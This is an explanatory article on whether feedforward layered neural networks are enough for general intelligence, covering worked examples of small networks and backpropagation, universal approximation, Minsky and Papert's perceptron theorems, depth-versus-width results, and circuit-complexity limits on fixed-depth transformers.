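# Are feedforward layered neural networks enough for general intelligence?

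## What is a feedforward layered network, and what is it said to lack?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. Those calculations use numbers set by training on examples rather than by a programmer. In a feedforward layered network, data passes through a series of layers in one direction, without returning to a layer it has left. The language models behind today's chatbots consist of stacked layers of this kind.

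People have disputed, in one form or another, whether such a design is enough for general intelligence since at least 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert drew attention to simple problems that the simplest neural networks could not solve. Critics say the design lacks loops, memory, built-in knowledge or a good enough way of learning. Defenders answer that more layers, data and training will be enough, or that small additions fill the gaps.

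### Units, weights and layers

A unit multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a further number called the bias, which people usually count among the weights. It then applies a nonlinear activation function to the sum. The usual choice inside a network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

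A layer is a set of units that all work on the same inputs at once. If x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights with one row per unit, b the list of biases and f the activation function, the layer's output is

h = f(Wx + b)

and h becomes the input of the next layer. Layers before the last one are "hidden", because the training examples give no target values for them. In a fully connected network, which textbooks also call a multilayer perceptron, every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another between input and output, which here is just the number of layers.

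A linear function of a linear function is another linear function, as the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* points out, so without activation functions a hundred layers could do no more than one. A single linear layer cannot do much, and in Minsky and Papert's example, which *Multilayer Perceptrons* retells, it cannot compute the exclusive-or, which is whether exactly one of two bits is 1.

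*Feedforward Neural Networks* also contains a network small enough to run by hand. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output should copy the second, and if the first is 0, the output should copy the third. A single layer fails at this too, but two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₃)

output = σ(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5)

Here σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the notation above, the hidden layer's W has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and b is (−1, 0). Take the input (1, 1, 0), for which the right answer is 1. Wx + b comes to (1, −1), ReLU turns that into (1, 0), and the output is σ(10 − 5) = 0.993. Other inputs work the same way:

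| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |

Each row of the table is one forward pass, meaning one run of data through the layers.

### How backpropagation changes a weight

A person chose those weights, but in practice training has to find them, usually by backpropagation. This method computes how a small change in each weight would change the error.

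Suppose the weight from h₁ to the output were 4 instead of 10. The input (1, 1, 0) would then give σ(4 − 5) = 0.269, far from the right answer of 1. The difference between the output and the right answer is 0.269 − 1 = −0.731. With a sigmoid output and the usual measure of error for yes-or-no answers, the derivative of the error for a weight is this difference multiplied by the number that came in through that weight. Since h₁ was 1, the derivative is −0.731. Training moves the weight a small way in the opposite direction. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the weight goes from 4 to 4.073.

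The hidden layer's share of the error is the difference multiplied by the old weight, or 4 × −0.731 = −2.924. So the weights from x₁ and x₂ to h₁ rise from 1 to 1.292, and the bias of h₁ rises from −1 to −0.708. The weight from x₃ doesn't change because x₃ was 0. The weights into h₂ and its bias don't change either, because its sum was negative and a slightly different negative number would still have become zero. The output's bias rises from −5 to −4.927. The updated network outputs 0.938 for (1, 1, 0).

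That is a large gain from one step, but the same step made the output for the input (1, 0, 0) worse, moving it from 0.007 to 0.073 when the right answer is 0. Each update improves the results for the examples that produced it and can worsen the results for others, so training goes through the whole set many times. *Feedforward Neural Networks* reports one run in which 10,000 rounds brought the worst error on this small task down to 1%. The final weights, such as 2.47 and −2.74, look nothing like the tidy hand-made ones, and another run could produce quite different weights. The same method also works for larger networks. One with 784 inputs (one per pixel), 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, about 407,000 weights in all, was trained to read handwritten digits and got 97.0% of unseen ones right.

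Backpropagation became widespread after *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that it could train hidden units to pick out useful features that nobody had specified. One network in the paper learned two matching family trees, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of the 104 facts of the form "Colin has an aunt, Jennifer", it got the remaining four right. One hidden unit had learned to separate the English from the Italians, and another had learned to separate the generations. However, the paper called the procedure "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

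### What the word "feedforward" rules out

A feedforward network is defined mainly by having no loops. Rumelhart and colleagues allowed connections that skip layers, but not connections within a layer or from a higher layer to a lower one. "Feedforward" describes the network in use, so the backward pass, which happens only in training, does not count as a loop.

The forum thread *Why are neural nets organised in layers, rather than as a DAG?* gives a stricter definition, in which a network is layered only if every connection runs from one layer to the next. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is any network of one-way connections without loops.) Most modern networks don't meet this definition because they include connections that skip layers, but this matters little to the debate. Contributors to the thread attribute the popularity of layers largely to hardware, since a layer is one big operation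 on arrays of numbers, which graphics chips do fast.

A network without loops also has no memory from one input to the next. If the small network above is given the input (1, 1, 0) a thousand times, its thousandth answer is the same as its first and takes the same number of multiplications. Leslie Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, made this a main complaint in *Deep neural networks*. Smith (2016) wrote that deep networks, as people mostly used them, treat each input independently of the others, while the world that an intelligent system must act in changes from moment to moment.

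The weights also normally stay fixed during use, so critics tend to list this with the other gaps. The practice is independent of the network's wiring. An engineer could run backpropagation on a feedforward network every evening, and a network with loops can have fixed weights too.

### Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

A convolutional network is a feedforward network designed for images and similar data. It slides a small window of weights across the image, so the same weights can detect an edge anywhere in it. A 3-by-3 window needs nine weights, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image needs 784. The designer assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This assumption is an example of an inductive bias, which is anything in a design or training method that makes a network favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

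A recurrent network feeds some of its own results back in as input. It processes text one word at a time and updates a running summary, h(t) = f(h(t−1), e(t)), where e(t) is the current word and h(t−1) is the summary so far. It can run for as many steps as the text has words, using the same weights at each step. In a 2015 passage quoted in the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton credited recurrent networks with progress on sequences such as text and speech. Because the steps must happen in order, recurrent networks use parallel hardware inefficiently. They also have to fit everything worth remembering into one summary, which, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), makes links between distant words hard to capture.

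Recurrent and feedforward networks are more similar than they sound. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that a recurrent network run for three steps is equivalent to a layered network with three layers that all share the same weights. The loop in a recurrent network lets it run for an open-ended number of steps, but a feedforward network with enough layers can match it for any number of steps fixed in advance.

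The transformer, introduced in 2017, drops the running summary and processes all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) in parallel. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and at each layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. For the third token, attention computes a weighted sum, a₃ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃, where each v comes from one token and each α measures how relevant that token is to the third. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the need for this with two sentences about a chicken that did not cross the road, one because "it was too tired" and the other because it was "too wide". The word "it" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, and attention lets the network draw on the relevant noun. After attention, each token's numbers go through a small fully connected network,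 and the two steps together make up a block. Transformers usually stack 12 to 96 blocks or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

A transformer contains fully connected networks but is not one, and the difference affects how well some of the old complaints apply. Training fixes how strongly one unit affects another in a fully connected network, whereas a transformer computes its α's afresh from the text each time. A fully connected network also has separate weights for each input slot, so what it learns about a word in slot 3 does not help with the same word in slot 7. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. Smith's complaint about ignoring recent history, made a year before the transformer appeared, applies less well to a network that takes in thousands of tokens of recent history as a single input. The limit on depth still applies, because a transformer with 96 blocks runs the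 same 96 blocks however hard the question is.

### One pass, many passes, and the system around them

A transformer is feedforward within a single forward pass. Information moves only upward, from each block to the next, and in ordinary language models it passes only from earlier tokens to later ones.

A single pass through the layers yields only one new token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, use the example "So long and thanks for". The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, including 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A separate procedure picks one, say "all", and adds it to the text. The longer text goes through the layers again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the network produces a special token that means stop. The layers involve no chance, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes; any randomness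 enters when the procedure picks a token.

Each token the network outputs becomes part of its next input, forming a loop much like the one in a recurrent network, with no fixed number of rounds. But this loop carries little information compared with the network's internal state. Although the network can use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens when it processes later ones, the result at the top of the stack returns to the bottom only as the chosen token. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, whereas the internal state at each position is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A model produces a chain of thought when it uses this loop to write out intermediate steps and read them before answering.

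Many disagreements arise because people use "the model" to mean different things. The network is the layers and their weights. A forward pass is one run through them. An AI system is everything used to answer the user, including the network, the loop that feeds text back in, and often other programs such as a search engine or calculator. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a system must find out which device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was made for. It searches for the remote and learns that the program was Front Row, searches for "Front Row" and finds nothing, tries "Front Row (software)", and answers that the keyboard's function keys can control it. The system ran a separate forward pass for each token it wrote and added the search results to the text along the way.

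A system built around a network can have abilities that the network lacks on its own. Some theorists have called transformers Turing-complete, meaning that they could in principle run any computer program. *Position* (2026) argues that this property "relies heavily on context management", or how the network's input text is maintained. Examples in a prompt can also teach a language model a new task without changing its weights, but Jurafsky and Martin observe that the model loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends.

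### Three different claims about general intelligence

Smith recalls that people once considered chess and translation good examples of machine intelligence. As programs mastered such tasks, researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" for what still seemed to be missing. There is no universally accepted definition, but a workable one is the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the range that people can, including unfamiliar problems. This definition concerns what a system can do, so it leaves consciousness aside. It also requires learning, so a system that knew a great deal but could not learn anything new would not meet it.

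Asked whether deep networks could be the basis for general intelligence, Smith said "not really" of plain feedforward networks, but argued that deep networks with recurrence, a connection to the outside world and perhaps more complex units were "the only show in town". Two people could agree on every technical point in Smith's paper and still give opposite answers to the question in its title, depending on what they mean by "deep networks".

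The phrase "cannot do it" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no setting of the weights would work. The standard example is a single linear layer, which provably cannot compute exclusive-or, so longer training or a faster computer would not help.

The claim that feedforward networks lack an ability may instead mean that suitable weights exist only in a network too large or too slow to be practical. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on an interval if the layer is wide enough, but *Feedforward Neural Networks* warns that the width may be prohibitive. This argument needs figures for how the network's size or running time grows with the problem, and it can weaken as computers get cheaper.

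Or it may mean that a network of reasonable size could do the job, but training will not find the right weights. Deep fully connected networks had this problem in the 1990s. According to Smith, the error barely changed over large regions of possible weights, so backpropagation had almost no gradient to follow and training was very slow. Nobody had shown that good weights did not exist, and later methods and faster machines made deep networks trainable. Failed experiments are therefore better evidence about the training method used than about the network.

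Critics slide between these claims, and so do defenders, who sometimes answer a complaint about learning with a theorem about what weights could exist. Ten objections make up most of the critics' case:

1. Theorems that networks can approximate any function promise only that suitable weights exist, not that the network is small enough to build or that training will find them.
2. A fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of consecutive steps, and some problems need more steps as they get longer.
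3. A single pass can run out of layers on questions that require several facts one after another, and writing out the steps helps only if the model writes down the right ones.
4. Text is a slow and narrow channel for intermediate results, so a network should be able to run its layers repeatedly before it writes anything.
5. A network that starts without built-in knowledge of objects, space or grammar needs far more data than a child does.
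6. Backpropagation can settle on weights that fit the examples and miss a better solution that the same network could represent.
7. Trained networks often fail on new combinations of parts that they handle well separately.
8. The brain is full of feedback connections, which suggests that intelligence depends on them.
9. A network whose weights stop changing after training cannot go on learning from experience as people do.
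10. Making networks bigger raises their scores without supplying any of the missing structure.

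## If these networks can approximate any function, what is the objection?

Defenders of feedforward networks cite the universal approximation theorem. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved much the same that year. If intelligence comes down to giving the right output for each input, some feedforward network ought to be able to do it. Critics accept the theorem but object that it guarantees very little.

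### Building a function out of bumps

The theorem applies to a continuous function g (one without jumps) whose inputs come from a closed and bounded region, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. For any tolerance ε above zero, there is some number of hidden units N, and some choice of weights, such that

|g(x) − [c₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_N f(w_N·x + b_N)]| < ε

for every x in the region. Here f is the activation function, each w and b belongs to one hidden unit, and the c's are the output weights. Cybenko assumed a continuous S-shaped activation function, and Hornik and colleagues allowed any function that climbs from 0 to 1. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues found that, among reasonably well-behaved activation functions, every one works unless it is a polynomial. Polynomials fail because the sum of any number of quadratics, say, is still at most a quadratic. ReLU is not a polynomial, so it works.

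With one input and ReLU units, the proof is short. Three units make a triangular bump of height 1, centred at b, that reaches a distance h to either side:

bump(x) = [ReLU(x − b + h) − 2ReLU(x − b) + ReLU(x − b − h)] / h

The first unit starts the rise, the second turns it into a fall, and the third flattens the graph again. Eleven of these bumps, centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with h = 0.1, can approximate x² between 0 and 1 if each is multiplied by the value of x² at its centre. Neighbouring bumps overlap and add up to straight lines, so the result is a chain of ten segments that meets the curve at 11 points and is never off by more than 0.0025. Halving the spacing cuts the largest error to a quarter, so the error can be made as small as required by using enough bumps.

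Bumps are harder to build with a single hidden layer when there are several inputs, because each unit's output varies in only one direction, and the general proofs use other methods. A second hidden layer makes bumps easy to build again. For example, ReLU(bump(x₁) + bump(x₂) − 1) is zero everywhere except near one point of the plane.

### What the theorem leaves open

This construction is more or less a lookup table, so its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten bumps along each axis, it needs 100 bumps for two inputs and 10^784 for an image of 784 pixels. Some functions need far fewer units. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that if a function's rapid wiggles are limited in a certain way, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of units, however many inputs there are. But the constant in front of 1/N depends on the function and can be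 enormous.

Universality is also common. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, and few people would conclude that polynomials are enough for intelligence. Similar theorems exist for transformers. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) says these theorems suggest that a "sufficiently large" transformer can simulate any algorithm, but leave open how many weights and layers it would need.

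The theorem also starts from a known function, whereas training starts from examples. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, closed part of this gap. They proved that for any fixed feedforward design made of standard parts, including a transformer with a fixed text length, a finite number of examples is enough to make the error rate on those examples a reliable guide to the error rate on new ones. For the two to differ by at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

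C(K + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, where C is a universal constant and K depends on the design but not on the task. The new cases must come from the same source as the old ones, and the proof gives no assurance that training will find the best weights. Since practically every standard design passes, Kratsios and colleagues consider the test too coarse for choosing between designs.

The theorem does not limit what a network outputs outside the region it covers. The 11 bumps for x² use 33 units, but ten units with corners at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9 can produce the same graph between 0 and 1. At x = 10, where the correct answer is 100, the network of bumps outputs 0 because all the bumps have ended, while the ten-unit network outputs 18.1 because its last segment continues in a straight line. Since the two networks match between 0 and 1, no example from that range could show which is better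 at 10.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Twenty years before Cybenko's proof, *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) studied a much more limited kind of network. Its perceptron has two stages. In the first, each detector computes a yes-or-no property of a black-and-white picture. In the second, a single unit adds up the answers, using adjustable weights, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Training changes only the second stage.

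Without limits on the detectors, there would be nothing to prove, since one detector could compute the whole function and the second stage could output its result. So Minsky and Papert limited either how many points each detector could depend on, which they called its order, or how far apart those points could be.

If each detector depends on one point, the perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t. With both points white the answer must be no, so t is at least 0. With one point black the answer must be yes, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t. Their sum is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the perceptron outputs yes when both points are black, although the answer should be no. A hidden layer of two ReLU units fixes this, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the right answer for all four inputs.

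Parity extends exclusive-or to any number of points, and is true when the number of black points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector depends on every point in the picture. Liu (2023) goes through the proof in *Reading Perceptrons*. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so a perceptron that computes it will still do so after its weights are averaged over all rearrangements of the points. This averaging turns the total vote into a polynomial in the number of black points. With n points, the vote has to cross the threshold n times as that number goes from 0 to n. This requires a polynomial of degree n, which requires a detector that depends on all n points.

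The weights also become enormous. Suppose each detector checks whether a particular set of points is entirely black, and the totals for "yes" and "no" must differ by at least 1. For a picture of 100 points, at least one weight must then be 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) or more.

But the parity theorem does not rule out computing parity with a network whose hidden units can each depend on the whole picture. For n points, n hidden threshold units are enough. The first switches on if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. Finding such weights by training is a separate problem.

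Minsky and Papert's best-known theorem is about connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Connectedness is harder for a perceptron to check than convexity, though it doesn't sound harder. A perceptron can check convexity with detectors that each depend on only three points, because a figure isn't convex if two points are black and a point on the line between them is white.

Connectedness has no such test. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end alone joins them, but changes at both ends leave two pieces. If every detector covers only a small area, none depends on both ends, so a change at the left end adds L to the vote and a change at the right adds R, whether or not the other change is made. For the figures with one change to be classified correctly, L and R must each be enough to take the vote past the threshold. L + R is then more than enough,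 so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected. The proof has the same form as the one for exclusive-or, with the ends of the figure in place of the two bits.

Limiting the number of points per detector doesn't help much more than limiting the distance between them. Liu explains that the number each detector needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points in the picture. For a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges join up, Minsky and Papert put it at "many hundreds". Yet a simple robot that moves around the picture and remembers two locations can determine connectedness. Liu concludes from this contrast that connectedness is "inherently serial".

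### How far the connectedness result stretches

These theorems extend to some networks with more layers. If each unit can depend on only a fixed number of inputs, a detector with a given number of layers can depend on only a limited number of points. With ten inputs per unit, for example, a three-layer detector can depend on at most 1,000 points. Minsky and Papert had no theorem for networks whose only restriction is that they have no loops, and wrote that "the monster of vacuous generality" returns in that case. They guessed that adding layers would prove "sterile", but called confirming or rejecting that guess an important research problem.

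Many readers mistook the guess for a result. According to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the message that reached funding agencies was simply that "perceptrons don't work". Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, that people had taken the book as proof that the neural network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He also called the book misleading for suggesting that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of the field.

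The overstated version was still around in 2010, when a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* had the impression that neural networks cannot in general detect connected components without some form of recursion. The commenter cited chapter 9 of *Perceptrons*, but the limits on perceptrons are in chapter 5, and chapter 9 describes the robot. The person who replied agreed that recurrent networks are more powerful and did not correct the claim about networks without loops.

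Minsky made the same leap in comments on LessWrong. He rightly pointed out that backpropagation could not refute the book's theorems, which are about whether suitable weights exist. But he also asserted that even a multilayer network without loops cannot recognise connectedness unless it has roughly as many layers as the picture has points, while admitting, "I don't yet have a decent proof of this". In an interview, he also called it a "false rumor" that networks with many layers had escaped the problem.

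The claim about the number of layers is wrong. A network can first find which points are one step apart, then which are within two steps, then four, then eight, so 14 rounds cover paths of up to 16,384 steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can determine whether a path joins two points among as many as 2^((d−20)/2). For the 10,000 points of a 100-by-100 picture, 47 layers are enough. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) has a similar result for deciding whether everything is in one piece. If standard conjectures hold, the number of layers still has to grow with the picture, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of points.

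### Twenty units or a thousand

Extra layers can also save a great many units. The clearest example is the tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units can produce it:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

If the output goes through the same two-unit calculation again, the graph has two peaks. T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, which produces one complete tent, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1, which produces a second. Each further layer doubles the number of straight pieces. A single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 ReLUs to produce 1,024 pieces, because those pieces meet at 1,023 corners and each ReLU adds at most one.

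| Times the tent map is applied | Straight pieces | Units needed with two per layer | Units needed in a single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | at least 1,048,575 |

Universal approximation requires only that a network get close to the target, so it need not match every corner. Counting crossings shows that a network with one hidden layer of 100 units cannot get close here. The graph for ten applications crosses the height ½ at 1,024 points, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into 1,025 intervals. The network has at most 101 pieces, so it can cross that height at most 101 times. It therefore stays on one side of ½ for long stretches while the target goes back and forth, and in at least 40% of the intervals it is on the wrong side throughout.

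*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) turned this argument into a general theorem. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network can compute exactly with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, but that any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units approximates with an average error of at least 1/64. The proof works because adding layers can multiply the number of crossings, while adding units to a layer only adds to it.

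The theorem guarantees a saving only when k is fairly large. For k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units and the theorem rules out only shallower networks with up to 1,024 units, so it guarantees no saving. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network limited to 20 layers needs more than a million units. A later version of the theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) needs a smaller difference in depth, because the number of layers in the deep network grows with k² instead of k³.

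A network would rarely need to compute a sawtooth with a million teeth, so how much this matters in practice depends on which other functions behave like it. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found a different example at about the same time. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), two hidden layers of moderate width can compute their functions, while a single hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But Telgarsky also proved that if the right answers are assigned at random to enough points, even a deep network of this size fails on most assignments. So depth helps when the function has structure that can be built up in stages. Telgarsky called finding out which functions have such structure a "tantalizing" open problem.

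The deep network in the example applies the same two-unit calculation ten times, so a recurrent network could compute the same function with two units.

### Can a network imitate a different algorithm at a bearable cost?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes extended this objection about efficiency to whole algorithms in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). His main example was tree search, in which a game-playing program considers possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, then picks the most promising first move. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, combines a neural network with a tree search that engineers wrote by hand.

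A recurrent network could in principle imitate any algorithm, including this kind of search. But Byrnes thought it would have to use parallel hardware to imitate a computer that does one thing at a time, and then use that computer to imitate a search that could have run in parallel. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this might be "factor-of-a-million inefficient". If general intelligence depends on even one such process, a pure network won't achieve it, although a network combined with a separate search program might.

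Byrnes also addressed the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Byrnes agreed with it, but pointed out that it doesn't imply that every general method will solve every problem given enough computing power. A fully connected network is also a general method, but according to Byrnes, no amount of computing power would let it do what a transformer does.

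The pseudonymous writer gwern objected in the comments that tree search was a bad example. A network called TreeQN builds and searches its own tree, and nothing suggests that it runs a million times slower. Gwern also argued that the networks in game-playing programs account for most of their playing strength, and that a larger network without search could match a smaller one with it. Another commenter disagreed, citing a 2020 experiment with AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, on a small Go board. Without search, MuZero played worse than a program at the level of a strong amateur. That counts against gwern's claim about playing strength, but it doesn't support the factor of a million, for which Byrnes never gave a calculation. Telgarsky's theorem proves that shallow networks must be enormous to approximate one family of functions, but Byrnes offered no comparable proof for tree search.

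Byrnes replied that people had deliberately added the tree-handling steps to TreeQN, but accepted that the original claim was too broad and corrected the post. The corrected claim is that any specific design, such as a transformer like GPT-3, will be hopelessly inefficient at some kinds of processing. This is much easier to defend, but it leaves open whether a different arrangement of the same basic operations could handle that processing efficiently. Byrnes became more willing to believe that future general AI would use those operations, but still expected that it might need many new ideas. In 2023 Byrnes warned readers not to assume continued agreement with "all or even most" of the post.

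Even the narrower claim matters only if general intelligence requires the process that these networks perform inefficiently. One commenter pointed out that people are generally intelligent even though they are very slow at multiplying matrices in their heads. Byrnes thought this was irrelevant because people can't directly access the low-level workings of their own brains, and a language model would also do badly if asked to simulate one of its own layers. Another commenter suggested that a network that can write text could avoid the inefficiency by writing commands for an ordinary computer, which could then run the tree search at full speed.

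## What can a fixed number of layers not compute?

If standard conjectures hold, a network needs more layers to check connectedness in larger pictures. An ordinary language model uses the same number of layers for every input, so some problems should eventually become too long to solve in a single forward pass. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires, have worked out which problems these are likely to be.

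### Circuits and TC0

A Boolean circuit computes with zeros and ones. The inputs feed into gates, which feed into other gates without forming loops, and the last gate gives the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. This is how long the computation takes if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready.

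Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem such as parity needs a different circuit for each input length n. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits made of these four kinds of gate can solve it with the same depth for every n and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. AC0 is defined the same way, but without majority gates.

Parity is in TC0. The network that computes it with n threshold units is close to a TC0 circuit, because a majority gate can test for any threshold if some of its inputs are constants. For example, a majority gate with five real inputs and two inputs fixed at 1 outputs 1 when at least two of the real inputs are 1. A few levels of gates are therefore enough for any number of inputs. AC0 is strictly weaker than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority.

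Minsky and Papert proved limits by pointing to parts of the picture that no single detector covered. That argument doesn't work against TC0, because a gate in a TC0 circuit can take the whole input at once.

### Why a transformer fits inside TC0

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC0 contains every problem that a transformer of fixed depth and limited precision can solve in one forward pass. "Limited precision" means that for a text of n tokens the network stores each number in at most c·log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. Without such a limit, a single number could encode an entire book. The limit is realistic, since log₂ n is about 20 for a text of a million tokens.

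The proof, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes it, replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and connects the circuits. Most of a layer's computation can be broken into operations on one or two numbers, such as a multiplication or a ReLU. A number with c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit with only a few levels of gates can look up the result in a table whose size is a fixed power of n.

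Attention must also add contributions from all n tokens, and the circuit needs majority gates to do this. To add n single bits, the circuit tests in parallel whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and the highest test passed gives the total. For longer numbers, it counts the 1s in each column of digits, then combines the column totals using a fixed number of further levels.

Suppose the computation in each layer takes 20 levels of gates. A transformer with 96 layers is then a circuit of depth 1,920, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a hundred million.

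If the number of bits of precision stays fixed as the text grows, the transformer can solve only problems in AC0. One reason is that attention cannot spread evenly over a long text. With eight bits after the binary point, the smallest weight above zero is 1/256, so a weight of 1/1,000 for each of 1,000 tokens rounds to zero.

### A thousand shuffles in ten rounds

Five cards start in the order ABCDE and can be shuffled in two ways. "Swap" exchanges the first two cards, and "cycle" moves the first card to the end. Doing swap, cycle, swap, cycle gives BACDE, ACDEB, CADEB and finally ADEBC.

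We can also get this result by combining the shuffles in pairs. Swap followed by cycle always leaves the first card where it is and moves the second to the end, so the four shuffles are the same as doing this combined shuffle twice. That gives ACDEB and then ADEBC. Combining works for any list of shuffles, because it doesn't matter which neighbours are combined first as long as they stay in order.

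Combining 1,024 shuffles from left to right takes 1,023 steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Combining them in pairs takes ten rounds. The first round leaves 512 shuffles, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. This still takes 1,023 combinations in total, but those in the same round can happen at the same time. A list twice as long needs only one more round, and a million shuffles need 20.

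Combining two shuffles is easy. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every pair. A network with a fixed number of layers could save rounds by combining more shuffles at a time. Combining them in groups of 32 would reduce 1,024 shuffles to one in two rounds, but the table would need about 3 × 10^66 entries to cover every possible group.

That rules out one method, but others might exist. With two cards there is a much better one. Each move either swaps the cards or leaves them alone, so the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. The order of the moves doesn't matter, so a circuit only has to count the swaps and find the parity, which a few levels of majority gates can do.

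With five cards, the order of the shuffles does matter, and David Barrington proved in 1986 that this makes the problem very general. Suppose we do or undo shuffle A only when one condition is true, and shuffle B only when another is. We do A, then B, then undo A, then undo B. If only one condition is true, its shuffle is done and then undone, so the cards end up where they started. If both are true, A and B can interfere with each other and leave the cards in a new order, so this list of shuffles computes the AND of the two conditions.

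With five cards, some choices of A and B produce a shuffle of the same kind, which can then serve as A or B in a larger calculation. With four or fewer cards, the results always cancel out completely after at most three levels of nesting, and circuits of fixed depth can combine the shuffles.

Barrington used this to turn any NC1 circuit into a list of five-card shuffles whose length is at most a fixed power of n. NC1 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. If TC0 circuits could combine any list of five-card shuffles, they could solve every problem in NC1, which most theorists believe they can't do.

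### Which parts are proved

TC0 provably contains the problems that these transformers can solve in one pass. But theorists have only conjectured that TC0 is smaller than NC1, so it is also only a conjecture that a fixed-depth transformer can't combine arbitrarily long lists of shuffles. The same is true of connectedness. Theorists know so little about TC0 that in August 2026 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* listed as an open question whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Nobody seems to have settled either question by early December.

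A proof of this kind of limit has to rule out every possible circuit, including designs nobody has thought of. Lance Fortnow makes this point about the P versus NP problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof that P and NP differ would have to show, among other things, that "every possible set of weights would fail" on a certain hard problem.

AI systems have recently proved limits that people had failed to prove for decades. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ, which means that a function called the permanent has no small algebraic circuits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the gates in these circuits add and multiply, whereas TC0 gates work with zeros and ones, and the result doesn't settle how TC0 compares with NC1.

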